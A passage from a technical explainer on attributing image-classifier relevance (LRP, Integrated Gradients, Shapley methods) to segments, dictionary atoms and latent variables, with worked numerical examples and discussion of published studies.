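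Cancellation can be useful when the pixel values are noisy. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a picture of a cat and a dog with attributions for the class "cat". Both animals have pixels with positive and negative attributions, but the sum is positive in the box around the cat and negative in the box around the dog.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also give a more formal argument, using a model with two input pixels. Its output peaks at 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and drops sharply when either one changes, so both pixels matter equally at the peak. Far from the peak, the output varies at random between 0 and 0.5. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels no attribution because its path crosses these irrelevant values, but the sum of the two attributions was stable. They conclude that regions are more reliable than pixels. However, the two pixels were the entire input, and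 Integrated Gradients fixes the total over the entire input by construction. Neither Integrated Gradients nor LRP guarantees this for a segment that covers only part of a picture.

### Correcting for size

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people, and it classified 88% of the test scans correctly. The researchers used LRP to compute the relevance of each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, and summed these values over the regions of a standard brain atlas. The sums mostly reflected how large each region was.

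They added two other measures. Relevance density is a region's mean relevance per voxel. Gain is the region's total relevance divided by the average total for the same region in healthy people. Healthy brains also receive some relevance for the class "Alzheimer's", so gain shows where patients differ from them. The regions with the highest gain were in the temporal lobe and included the hippocampus, which the disease is known to damage.

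Böhle and colleagues also varied the propagation rule's β from 0 to 1 and checked how much the top ten regions changed. The ranking by sum was the most stable, followed by density, while the ranking by gain was unstable. Region size largely determines the ranking by sum and doesn't depend on β, so the stability of that ranking is less reassuring than it seems.

Comparing patients on a single region gives better evidence that the pooled scores carry information. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there, with a correlation of −0.56 between volume and relevance. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, showed no significant correlation. The size bias cannot explain this result, because the researchers warped every scan to the same reference brain first.

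Unlike ordinary segments, atlas regions also recur in every scan, so researchers can compare or average their scores across patients.

Later LRP studies of dementia kept the density measure. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* justifies it by arguing that a little relevance spread over a large area may be statistical noise, while a concentrated cluster could mark a structural change. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, computed densities for 100 regions and aggregated them into 24 larger units such as lobes and hemispheres. They also expressed each value as a deviation from the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and brain size, scanned at the same magnetic field strength.

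XRAI corrects for size as well, and it reduces the dependence on boundaries by using many overlapping segments. It works as follows:

1. Segment the picture six times, at scales from fine to coarse, and drop segments smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Widen every segment by 5 pixels, so that it includes the edges of objects.
3. Compute the pixel attributions $A_i$ with Integrated Gradients, using both a black and a white reference image.
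4. Starting from an empty mask $M$, add the segment $s$ with the largest gain per unit of new area, and repeat until the mask covers the picture or no segments remain.

The gain in the last step is

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

where $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment that the mask does not yet cover. (The published results use a variant that averages over the segment and the mask together.) The order in which segments enter the mask is the explanation.

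To test the ranking, Kapishnikov and colleagues started from a blurred picture and sharpened the highest-ranked areas first. For a ResNet50 classifier, the area under the resulting confidence curve was 0.749 with XRAI and 0.575 with the same kind of Integrated Gradients attributions ranked pixel by pixel. The improvement must come from pooling, though it may partly reflect the test itself, since a picture with whole regions in focus looks more natural to a classifier than one with scattered sharp pixels.

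### Choosing the segments

The number of segments determines how much detail pooling removes. A single segment covering the whole picture gives the total relevance, and segments of one pixel give the original heat map. Between these extremes, larger segments are easier to name, but more positive and negative relevance can cancel within them.

The segmentation algorithm also matters, even at a fixed number of segments. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) compared five algorithms within LIME on 100 photographs, adjusting their settings to produce similar numbers of segments. Four were conventional algorithms that group pixels by colour and position. The fifth was Segment Anything (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects in any picture. SAM produced about 21 segments per photograph.

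SAM's raw output does not suit a segment decoder because its masks overlap and leave gaps. For example, SAM may outline both a person and the person's shirt. If two masks cover a pixel, two units contribute to it, and the proof above no longer holds. To remove the overlaps and gaps, Knab and colleagues discard masks smaller than 500 pixels and arrange the rest in a tree with parts below wholes. They then keep only the top level and assign each gap to the nearest segment.

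With SAM, LIME's explanations passed the deletion check, which removes the segments LIME selected, in 72 of the 100 photographs, compared with 33 to 44 for the conventional algorithms. The explanations based on SAM were also larger (0.17 against 0.12 to 0.15 on the paper's compactness measure), so the check removed somewhat more of the picture, which may account for part of the difference. In a user study, 87 participants rated the SAM explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best algorithm. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not match how the model works. They also expect SAM to do worse where recognising the meaningful parts takes specialist knowledge.

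*SAM-Sode* (2026) uses attributions to help choose the segments, reversing the usual order. To explain detectors of tiny bacteria, it prompts SAM 3, a newer version of SAM, with each high-attribution point and the detector's box around the bacterium. It then uses the resulting masks to filter the scattered attributions, which produces cleaner maps. However, using the box assumes that the evidence lies on the object. If the detector relied on something in the background, the filter could remove the attributions that show this.

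### Nested segments

In *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues built a decoder to show first which object mattered and then which of its parts did. Apicella and colleagues developed it further in their paper on autoencoders.

The decoder requires nested segmentations. Any contour at a coarse level must reappear at every finer level, and contours must stay in place when regions merge, so each fine segment lies inside exactly one coarse segment.

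With $K$ levels of segmentation, the decoder has $K + 1$ layers. In the first $K$ layers, a weight is 1 if the finer region lies inside the coarser one and 0 otherwise. Layer $K$ links the finest segments to their pixels. The final layer multiplies each pixel position by the pixel's value. When every coarse segment has the value 1, so does every finer one, and the output is the original picture.

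Each finer region has only one contributor, so the earlier proof applies at every level. A coarse segment's score is the sum of the scores of the finer segments inside it:

$$R_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j \text{ inside } i} R_j^{(k+1)}$$

The finest level gets the same scores as it would from a flat decoder with the same segments. The hierarchy only organises them for the reader.

The method explains a prediction by selecting the most relevant segment at the coarsest level, then the most relevant segment inside that one, and so on. For a photograph that VGG16 correctly labelled "bald eagle", it selected the head at the first level and the head plumage and beak at the second. For a flamingo, the body ranked first in relevance and the sky second, and the next level singled out the S-shaped neck. The sky also ranked second for a pelican. The network may have learned to associate these birds with open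 sky, but sky is often a large segment, and a large segment can get a high score by summing many small relevances. Dividing each score by the segment's area would help to separate these two possibilities.

Two of the classifier's mistakes show how the method might help someone debug a model. VGG16 labelled a dog in a wig as a poodle, although it was clearly another breed, and the selected segments suggested that the wig was responsible. It also labelled a cat as a bow tie, apparently because the cat's head was near the neck of a shirt and the rest of its body was hidden. Testing these explanations would require further experiments, such as replacing the wig and checking whether the model still predicts "poodle".

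Selecting from coarse to fine can also miss important evidence. Suppose the first two pixels of the example had relevances of 7 and −6 instead of 2 and −1. The segment {1, 2} would still score 1, so the method would choose {3, 4} and then pixel 3, which has a relevance of 6. It would miss pixel 1, which has the highest relevance in the picture.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) states that this kind of search is safe if every part of an uninformative region is also uninformative. Its method, h-Shap, divides the picture into quadrants and runs the model on all 16 combinations of visible and masked quadrants. From these it computes each quadrant's Shapley value and subdivides only the quadrants whose value exceeds a threshold. The condition holds when one instance of the target is enough for a positive answer, as when a single infected cell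 makes a blood sample positive. Summed relevances do not generally meet the condition, because positive and negative relevances within a region can cancel.

Even in suitable tasks, h-Shap fails if its regions become too small. In blood samples with malaria, patches of 5 × 5 pixels showed too little of a cell for the network to recognise it, and the map failed. Fixed quadrants may also cut through the object of interest.

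*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quadrants with regions that follow the shapes in the picture. Starting from single pixels, the algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the smallest combination of colour range, area and perimeter, until one region covers the whole picture. These merges form a tree. The method then works down from the top of the tree, repeatedly splitting the region with the largest total value, until it has used its budget of 100 to 1,000 runs of the model.

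A region's value is an approximate Shapley value. When the method splits a region into two halves, it measures the effect of each half with and without the other and averages the two results. It uses a region's total value to decide where to split, so it may not split a region whose positive and negative parts cancel. For display, it divides each region's value evenly among its pixels, so the colours show the mean value per pixel.

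Rashid and colleagues criticise LIME for fixing its segments in advance, because a poor segmentation then cannot be refined. They would like to use SAM's masks, but these do not form the regular hierarchy that their formula needs. In their study, 20 participants ranked the ShapBPT map first in 51% of cases, compared with 10% for LIME and 6% for a hierarchy of rectangles. The difference between the two hierarchies suggests that people value regions that follow the outlines of objects.

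### When pixels interact

For the linear model of the four-pixel example, a segment's score is the amount by which the model's output would fall without that segment. Setting pixels 3 and 4 to zero lowers the output from 8 to 1, a drop of 7, which is the score of {3, 4}.

The effect of one region on a network's output can depend on another region. For example, one model might output the larger of two values, as a max-pooling layer does, and another might output the smaller. ReLU neurons can compute both functions without biases. The two segments below are single pixels with values 3 and 2, and removing a segment means setting its pixel to zero.

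| Model | Segment | LRP-0 score | Drop when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger value (output 3) | A, value 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| | B, value 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller value (output 2) | A, value 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| | B, value 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first model, segment A receives the whole score, but removing it lowers the output only from 3 to 2, because the output then comes from B. In the second, A has a score of zero, although removing it lowers the output to zero. The LRP scores and the Shapley values both add up to the output, while the drops from removing each segment add up to 1 in the first model and 4 in the second.

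Teneggi and colleagues discuss a larger case of the same kind, in which a picture contains six crosses and a detector needs only one. Each cross has a Shapley value of 1/6. Removing one cross doesn't change the detector's answer, but removing all six does. These results are all correct, but the Shapley value measures each cross's share of the output, while removal measures how the output changes without the removed crosses.

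With the right segment boundaries, a segment's score can equal the drop in output that removing the segment would cause. Suppose a ReLU network has no biases and the pixels of a segment interact only with one another. The output is then the sum of one function of the segment and another function of the rest of the picture. Multiplying all the inputs of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the gradient times the input, summed over the segment, equals the segment's entire contribution to the output. Under LRP-0, this sum is the segment's score, so the score exactly matches the drop. This favours segments that keep together the pixels the model combines, but a segmentation algorithm that groups pixels by colour has no information about which pixels those are.

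Segment scores do not show interactions between segments. Böhle and colleagues give the example of a pattern in the hippocampus that counts as evidence of disease only if a certain structure appears in another part of the brain. Pooling would give each region a score but would not show this dependence.

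## What does a dictionary atom's score mean?

An atom's score is its weight in the picture multiplied by the model's response to its pattern:

$$R_k = u_k\,(v_k \cdot c)$$

An atom's score is high when the atom is strongly present and the model responds strongly to it. A segment always has a weight of 1, but an atom's weight comes from a coding algorithm, and two algorithms can give different weights for the same picture and dictionary.

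### Learning the atoms

Sparse dictionary learning has to find the atoms $V$ and the weights $U$ together, which is difficult because the problem has many local solutions. Finding either with the other fixed is much easier. The usual algorithms therefore start from random values, improve the weights, then the atoms, and repeat until the error stops falling. The result can depend on the starting values.

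The penalty on the atoms determines what they look like. A simple penalty adds up the absolute values of an atom's pixels. It makes many pixels zero but ignores their positions, so fifty scattered pixels cost as much as fifty that form an eye. For their face photographs in 2020, Apicella and colleagues used a method based on structured sparse principal component analysis (SSPCA), which takes position into account. Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2009), in *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, built its penalty from groups of pixels:

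$$\Omega(v) = \sum_{G} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in G} (d_i^G v_i)^2}$$

Each group $G$ contains all the pixels on one side of a straight line across the picture, and the $d_i^G$ are fixed positive weights. The penalty sets whole groups to zero. Setting the left, right, top and bottom of the picture to zero leaves a rectangle, and diagonal lines allow other convex shapes. Jenatton and colleagues used a stronger variant because the original penalty did not make the atoms sparse enough.

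"Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis" (SSPCA) learned 36 atoms from face photographs of 38 × 27 pixels. SSPCA found compact areas such as the mouth and the eyes, while non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method, found scattered patterns. In a test of recognising people wearing sunglasses or scarves, using dictionaries learned only from uncovered faces, SSPCA did better than both the older method and sparse atoms without the position penalty. The paper attributes this to SSPCA's local atoms. The experiment supports the claim that the atoms are local, but it doesn't test whether another classifier relies on the same parts.

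Non-negative matrix factorisation requires every atom and every weight to have no negative entries. Nothing can then be subtracted, so a rebuilt picture is a sum of parts. Apicella and colleagues chose a sparse version of it for their digits and clothes because purely additive atoms are easier to read. Non-negativity alone does not guarantee parts, however. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, obtained mouths, noses and eyes from a set of well-aligned faces but whole faces from a set with poorer alignment. He fixed this by prescribing each atom's sparseness, which he defined for $n$ pixels as

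$$\text{sparseness}(v) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |v_i| \,/ \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

An atom with one non-zero pixel has a sparseness of 1, and a uniform atom has 0. The four-pixel atom $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ has a sparseness of 0.59. When Hoyer raised the prescribed sparseness from 0.5 to 0.75 for the poorly aligned set of faces, the atoms changed from whole faces to parts of faces.

Sparse weights can have the opposite effect. When Hoyer required each atom to appear in only a few pictures and left the atoms unconstrained, the atoms he got were whole faces, even with the well-aligned set, because each atom had to account for more of a picture. The goal of using few atoms in an explanation therefore competes with the goal of keeping them small.

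Apicella and colleagues wanted both, along with a low reconstruction error and atoms that differ from one another. They warned that atoms can also become too sparse, turning into uninterpretable clouds of dots. Reducing their dictionary from 200 atoms to 25 made the atoms in an explanation more distinct, raising the mean distance between them from 2.3 to 2.8 over ten pictures, but it must also have worsened the reconstruction. They had found that capturing more than 95% of the variance in the pictures took at least 100 principal components, and no 25 atoms can capture more variance than 25 principal components. The smaller dictionary therefore misses at least 5% of the variance, which would go into the residual if a decoder were placed in front of the classifier.

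### An atom's weight and the model's response

To code a new picture, the algorithm keeps the atoms fixed and solves the same problem for the weights alone. For example, the four-pixel picture $x = (2, 1, 3, 1)$ has the context vector $c = (1, -1, 2, 1)$ and a score of 8. If the dictionary has the atoms $v_1 = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 0, 1, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0, 0, 1, 0)$, and the code is $(1, 1, 2)$, the weighted atoms add up to $(1, 1, 3, 1)$ and leave a residual of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$.

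| | Weight | Model's response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Atom 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Atom 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Segments never share a pixel, but atoms 2 and 3 both cover pixel 3, which has a relevance of 6. Atom 2 supplies one of the pixel's three units of brightness, so it gets 2 of the 6. Atom 3 supplies the other two units and gets 4.

Atom 1 is present in the picture but scores zero, because the model responds positively to one of its pixels and equally negatively to the other. The same cancellation can hide evidence inside a segment. An absent atom also scores zero, even if its absence decided the classification. For example, the stroke that would close the top of a 4 and make it a 9 has no weight in a picture of a 4. Printing the weight and the response next to each score would let a reader tell these cases apart.

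The two factors, an atom's weight and the model's response to it, can be compared between atoms only if the atoms all have the same length. As Hoyer notes, multiplying an atom by some number and dividing its weight by the same number leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rescaling also leaves the atom's score unchanged, but it changes both the weight and the model's response.

### One picture, several codes

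We now add a fourth atom, $v_4 = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Atom 2 is the sum of atoms 3 and 4, so we can replace any amount of atom 2 in a code with the same amount of both atom 3 and atom 4. All the codes in the table rebuild $(1, 1, 3, 1)$ and leave the same residual.

| Weights of atoms 1 to 4 | Sum of absolute weights | Scores of atoms 1 to 4 | Residual's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 0 | 4 | 0, 3, 4, 0 | 1 |
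| 1, 0, 3, 1 | 5 | 0, 0, 6, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 0, −2 | 6 | 0, 9, 0, −2 | 1 |
| 1, 10, −7, −9 | 27 | 0, 30, −14, −9 | 1 |

Every row uses the same model, picture, pixel relevances and dictionary, and every row adds up to 8, but atom 2's score ranges from 0 to 30.

The same thing happens whenever a weighted sum of atoms is zero. If $Vn = 0$ for a nonzero list of weights $n$, adding $t$ times $n$ to the code changes no pixel, but it changes atom $k$'s score by $t\, n_k (v_k \cdot c)$. These changes sum to zero because $\sum_k n_k (v_k \cdot c) = (Vn) \cdot c = 0$, so checking conservation cannot reveal the problem. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than pixels, always has such weights. A smaller one has them only if some atoms are combinations of others, as here.

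The choice between the codes falls to the coding algorithm. The first three use three atoms each, so counting atoms does not separate them. A light penalty on the sum of absolute weights, of the kind that Schnake and colleagues use, leads to the scores in the first row. Orthogonal matching pursuit, another standard algorithm, leads to those in the second. It repeatedly adds the atom that best matches what remains of the picture, comparing atoms at equal length, and then refits the weights of all the atoms it has chosen. It starts with atom 3, which accounts for all of pixel 3, and later needs atom 4 for pixel 4, so it never uses atom 2. (Both algorithms would give atom 1 a weight of 1.5, which fits slightly better. The model's response to atom 1 is zero, so none of the scores change.)

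One reader would therefore learn that atom 2 contributed 3 of the 8 points, and another that it contributed nothing. Both divisions of the score are correct, so a published atom score should come with the name and settings of the algorithm that produced the code.

The last two rows show how atoms with weights of opposite sign can inflate each other's scores. Pixels 3 and 4 have a total relevance of 7, but atom 2 gets 9 or 30 because other atoms subtract the excess. This can't happen if all atoms and weights are non-negative, because then no atom can contribute more brightness to a rebuilt pixel than the pixel has. In the example, that limits atom 2's score to between 0 and 3. The original SSPCA allows negative weights, but Jenatton and colleagues say that a non-negative version needs only one extra step.

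Apicella and colleagues worried about a milder form of the problem, in which several similar atoms share the influence that belongs to one. Their remedy was to remove similar atoms, but one can also keep them and report their total score. The scores of atoms 2, 3 and 4 add up to 7 in every row because together they rebuild the same part of the picture. A group's total is stable as long as the weights outside the group and the residual stay the same.

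### When is the code unique?

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* gives a simple test for uniqueness.

The 2025 paper uses the dictionary's spark, which is the size of the smallest set of atoms in which one can be rebuilt exactly from the others. If the spark is greater than $2m$, no picture has two different exact codes with $m$ atoms or fewer, because the difference between two such codes would be a combination of at most $2m$ atoms that adds up to zero. In the example, atoms 2, 3 and 4 give a spark of 3, so the test guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single atom.

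Real codes leave a residual, so we can't expect exact uniqueness. A more forgiving condition, restricted isometry, requires every small set of atoms to be nearly at right angles to one another. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) assume a version of this condition, low reconstruction error, and atoms that occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that two separately learned dictionaries then nearly agree, as do their codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. This is enough agreement for atom scores, because reordering the atoms only reorders the scores, and flipping an atom's sign also flips its weight, leaving its score unchanged.

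Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that rebuilds the data equally well but uses different atoms for some inputs. A stable dictionary therefore does not guarantee stable codes. In their experiments, they learned two dictionaries of 4,096 atoms each from the internal activations of DINOv2, a vision network, allowing 40 atoms per input. When they paired each atom with its closest match in the other dictionary, the average cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means identical directions. Yet the sets of atoms used for the same input overlapped by only 52% with the trained encoders and 32% with orthogonal matching pursuit. On artificial data built from known atoms, their best method reached an overlap of 99.7%, so the problem is not inherent in large dictionaries.

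These figures are for activations, and dictionaries of pictures may behave differently. The same procedure could test these dictionaries by learning each one twice, pairing the atoms and comparing their scores on the same picture.

Learning the atoms adds further ambiguity. *DB-KSVD* (2025) points out that infinitely many pairs of dictionary and weights fit the data without a sparsity constraint, and that even with this constraint the solution is not guaranteed to be unique in general. Guarantees do exist for special cases, and *BLISS* (2026) reviews conditions on the weights under which a dictionary without redundant atoms is unique up to the scale and order of its atoms.

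These theorems only partly answer whether the atoms are the right parts. They assume that a sparse sum of patterns generated the data, which does not fit photographs well because a nearer object hides what is behind it instead of adding to it. Even a unique dictionary describes the pictures, not the classifier, so an atom can join two pixels that the model treats in opposite ways, as atom 1 does.

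### The residual's share

Apicella and colleagues enter the residual as the bias of the decoder's output neurons. Bach and colleagues give the amount that passes through a neuron with a bias $b_j$ and a total $z_j$:

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

In the decoder, $b_j$ is the residual at a pixel and $z_j$ is the pixel's value. Pixel 1 of the example has a residual of 1, a value of 2 and a relevance of 2, so half of its relevance goes to the atoms and the bias absorbs the other half. If the atoms overshoot the pixel's value, the residual is negative and the atoms get more relevance than the pixel had. For example, if the atoms rebuild a pixel of value 1 as 2, they get twice its relevance.

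Bach and colleagues mention that the absorbed relevance could be redistributed among the inputs. For a dictionary, this would restore the total but credit atoms with details they did not reconstruct. In the example, atom 1 is the only atom at pixel 1, so it would receive the missing 1 and appear to support the class. It is better to give the residual its own entry. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* treats a bias this way, as a neuron that is always on and has its own relevance.

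A small residual can have a large share of the relevance. The residual in the example accounts for 1/15 of the picture's squared brightness but 1/8 of the score, and its share of the score would be much higher if the model responded more strongly to pixel 1. Dictionary learning keeps patterns that recur in many pictures, so a rare scratch or watermark will probably end up in the residual. If the classifier relies on that mark, the list of atoms omits the most important part of the explanation.

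The scores also depend on the coding settings. The penalty on absolute weights reduces the weights as well as the number of atoms, and the residual takes up the difference. With $\lambda = 1$ in the coding problem from Schnake and colleagues, the code becomes $(1, 1, 1, 0)$. The atoms then score 0, 3, 2 and 0, and the residual's share rises from 1 to 3. So an atom can lose relevance to the residual simply because the user chose a sparser code.

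The residual's share, $r \cdot c$, takes one line of code to compute, so there is little reason to leave it out. It is essential when it is as large as the scores of the displayed atoms, or when comparing dictionaries, penalties or images. Positive and negative terms in the sum can cancel, so a share near zero is reassuring only if the positive and negative totals are both small. A large share is a reason to look at the residual's relevance map, $r_i c_i$, before trusting the atoms.

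### Latent variables as units

A linear decoder can only add fixed patterns, so it is poorly suited to properties such as hair length. In their later work on portraits, Apicella and colleagues used a β-VAE with ten latent variables. A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder trained with extra weight, set by the number β, on keeping the latent variables close to independent bell curves. The aim is a disentangled representation, in which each variable controls one property of the picture.

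With LRP-0 and ReLU neurons in the decoder, the score of latent variable $h_k$ is

$$R_k = h_k \sum_i c_i\, \frac{\partial D_i}{\partial h_k}$$

where $D_i$ is pixel $i$ of the decoder's output. The derivatives take the place of the atom. They form a pattern that shows how the picture would change if the variable moved slightly, and this pattern differs from one portrait to the next. Near any given code, a ReLU decoder is a linear function plus a constant, so the picture splits into three parts:

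$$x_i = \sum_k h_k \frac{\partial D_i}{\partial h_k} + B_i + r_i$$

The term $B_i$ comes from the decoder's biases and can be large. Suppose a decoder with one latent variable computes a pixel as $5 + 2h$, and $h$ is 0.5. The variable supplies 1 of the pixel's value of 6, so it gets a sixth of the pixel's relevance, and the bias gets the rest. In a portrait, the biases can supply much of what all faces have in common, so the ten scores may add up to far less than the classifier's output. The biases' share should therefore have its own entry, next to the residual's.

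Apicella and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule instead of LRP-0, and software packages can differ in how they handle biases under that rule. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compares two packages on a network with one input of 1, one weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, whose output is 0.75. With α = 1, innsight gives the input a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate gives it 1. Such differences could compound in a decoder with many layers that have biases.

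The paper describes the residual as an extra layer stacked on the decoder, with weights of zero and biases equal to $r$. That layer would output only the residual and discard the rebuilt face. It has to either run beside the decoder, with the two outputs added together, or pass the decoder's output through and add $r$ to it.

A reader can look at an atom, which is a picture, but a latent variable is only a number. Apicella and colleagues varied the two most relevant variables while keeping the others fixed. This shows how those two change the decoder's pictures near one portrait, but not which of the changes the classifier responds to. If a variable alters both hair and jaw, its score covers both. Running the classifier on the varied portraits would at least confirm that its output changes, though the stored residual still contains details of the original hair and may no longer fit the new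 picture.

Identifiability is a problem for latent variables too. If they follow independent bell curves of equal width centred at zero, rotating the latent space leaves their distribution unchanged. A decoder that first reverses the rotation then produces the same pictures from different variables. Suppose two latent variables have the values $(2, 0)$ and the classifier's output has the derivatives $(3, 1)$ with respect to them. Multiplying each value by its derivative gives scores of 6 and 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the scores are 4 and 2. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) cites a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that learning disentangled variables from unlabelled data is impossible without strong built-in assumptions. It also proves that the variables are identifiable if we assume that they change the picture in directions at right angles to each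 other.

Ordinary variational autoencoders come close to meeting this condition. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reviews work showing that their standard training aligns the latent variables with the directions in which the data vary most around each point. These directions match meaningful properties only if the dataset happens to vary in the right way. Hair may have stood out in the portraits because it differs so much from person to person. A cue that varies little, such as a faint mark from one of the cameras, may get no latent variable. If the classifier relies on that cue, its relevance then goes to the residual.

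## How much does the propagation rule change the result?

Putting a decoder in front of a model means choosing propagation rules in two places. The rules inside the model determine the pixel relevances, and therefore the context vector on which every unit score depends. The rule at the decoder determines how much of each pixel's relevance reaches each unit.

### Rules inside the model

This example reuses the small network with inputs 1, 2 and 1, whose hidden neurons A and B hold relevances of 6 and 4. The units are two atoms, P = (1, 1, 0) and Q = (0, 1, 1), each with a weight of 1, which together rebuild the input exactly. In the table, only the rule in the network's lower layer varies, and the decoder always uses LRP-0. α1β0 means LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0.

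| Rule | Context vector | Score of P | Score of Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, 3, 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| LRP-ε (ε = 1) | 3, 2.3, 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | 3.43, 2.71, 1.14 | 6.14 | 3.86 | 10 |
| α1β0 | 3, 2.5, 2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| α2β1 | 6, 5, −2 | 11 | 3 | 14 |

Atom Q receives 30% of the total relevance under LRP-0, 45% under α1β0 and 21% under α2β1. It covers the third input, which lowers A and raises B. The α1β0 rule ignores the decrease in A, while α2β1 exaggerates it.

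The total is 14 because α − β = 1 conserves relevance only when a neuron has contributions of both signs. B has only positive ones, so the β term has nothing to subtract and B passes on twice its relevance.

Higgs and colleagues explain the differences between rules by the reference point each one implies. LRP-0 compares a neuron's inputs with zero. The α1β0 rule moves only the positively contributing inputs towards zero and leaves the opposing ones unchanged, so the opposing inputs get no relevance. On their weather-like test system, the signed scores of LRP-ε and LRP-γ both had a correlation of 0.95 with Gradient × Input, compared with 0.68 for α1β0. The maps they show use α1β0 in only one layer and LRP-ε in the rest.

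They also derived reference attributions from the system's known equations. Most methods of the matching type reached a correlation of at least 0.86 with the reference's magnitudes, but α1β0 did not. However, the reference has the same form as Gradient × Input, which favours rules close to that method. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), raising γ, especially in the lower layers, can improve the scores by other standards, making them more robust and bringing them closer to Shapley values.

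### When LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input

LRP-0 matches Gradient × Input in networks built only from linear layers, ReLU neurons and max-pooling. The match also requires each denominator to include the neuron's bias, and the backward pass to start from the class score before softmax converts it to a probability. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) take the condition on layer types from earlier work.

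Whether LRP-0 and the chain rule give the same result depends on the activation function. If neuron $j$ has the total $z_j$, the activation function $g$ and the context value $c_j$, LRP-0 passes $c_j\, g(z_j)/z_j$ to the layer below, while the chain rule passes $c_j\, g'(z_j)$. For a ReLU neuron, both rules multiply $c_j$ by 1 when the neuron is active and by 0 when it is not. For a tanh neuron with a total of 2, LRP-0 multiplies $c_j$ by 0.48 and the chain rule multiplies it by 0.07. The digit classifier in the 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues had tanh neurons, so its LRP maps were not Gradient × Input maps.

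Where the conditions hold, LRP-0 scores inherit the gradient's noise. This noise is a common reason for using other rules in the lower layers.

### The alpha-beta rule at the decoder

In a segment decoder, each pixel has one contributor, its own segment, and the contribution is the pixel's value $x_i$. A positive pixel therefore has no negative contributions and passes $\alpha R_i$ to its segment. A negative pixel has no positive ones and passes $-\beta R_i$. The segment's score becomes

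$$R_k = \alpha \sum_{i \in k,\; x_i > 0} R_i \;-\; \beta \sum_{i \in k,\; x_i < 0} R_i$$

instead of the plain sum. The next table applies this to two segments of two pixels each.

| Pixel values | Pixel relevances | Plain sum | α2β1 | α1β0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | 3, 4 | 7 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The first segment has more relevance than the second, but both versions of the alpha-beta rule rank it lower. With α2β1, the evidence at the first segment's negative pixel even counts against the class.

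If no pixel is negative, the rule multiplies every segment's score by α and the ranking stays the same. But many networks take inputs normalised around zero. Bach and colleagues shifted their digits so that the pixel values averaged zero, and networks for photographs often subtract the average colour, which makes dark pixels negative. The score of a dark object could then be reversed.

In a nested decoder, each additional level multiplies the scores by α again. With α = 2, a coarse segment's score is twice the sum of the scores of the finer segments inside it, so it is no longer comparable with theirs.

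Apicella and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule in their study of segments and autoencoders, but they give no values for α and β and do not mention a separate rule for the decoder. Their segment scores may well be correct, since LRP-0 at the decoder would have produced the plain sums. Anyone repeating the study would need to know which rule they used at the decoder.

Dictionaries have a related problem. Suppose a pixel has relevance 4, and two atoms contribute 1 and −2 to its value, which is therefore −1. LRP-0 gives the first atom −4 and the second 8. The α1β0 rule gives all 4 to the first atom, although that atom moved the pixel's value away from −1. LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution, so the denominator is 2 − 2 = 0 and the shares are undefined.

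Both rules suit neurons with a positive total, which every active ReLU neuron has. A linear decoder can output negative pixels, so LRP-0 is safer for the decoder. Merging the decoder with the model's first layer also avoids negative outputs if that layer ends in ReLU neurons. If the code contains negative weights, LRP-γ in the merged layer should boost positive contributions, as in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, rather than positive connection weights.

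### The bounded-input rule

The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule uses the lowest and highest allowed pixel values, $l_i$ and $h_i$, to make every contribution non-negative. A pixel's contribution is $(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}$ for a positive weight and $(x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}$ for a negative one. The rule compares each pixel with the allowed value that would lower the neuron's total the most. For example, if pixels range from −1 to 1, a pixel of 0 contributes 2 through a weight of either 2 or −2.

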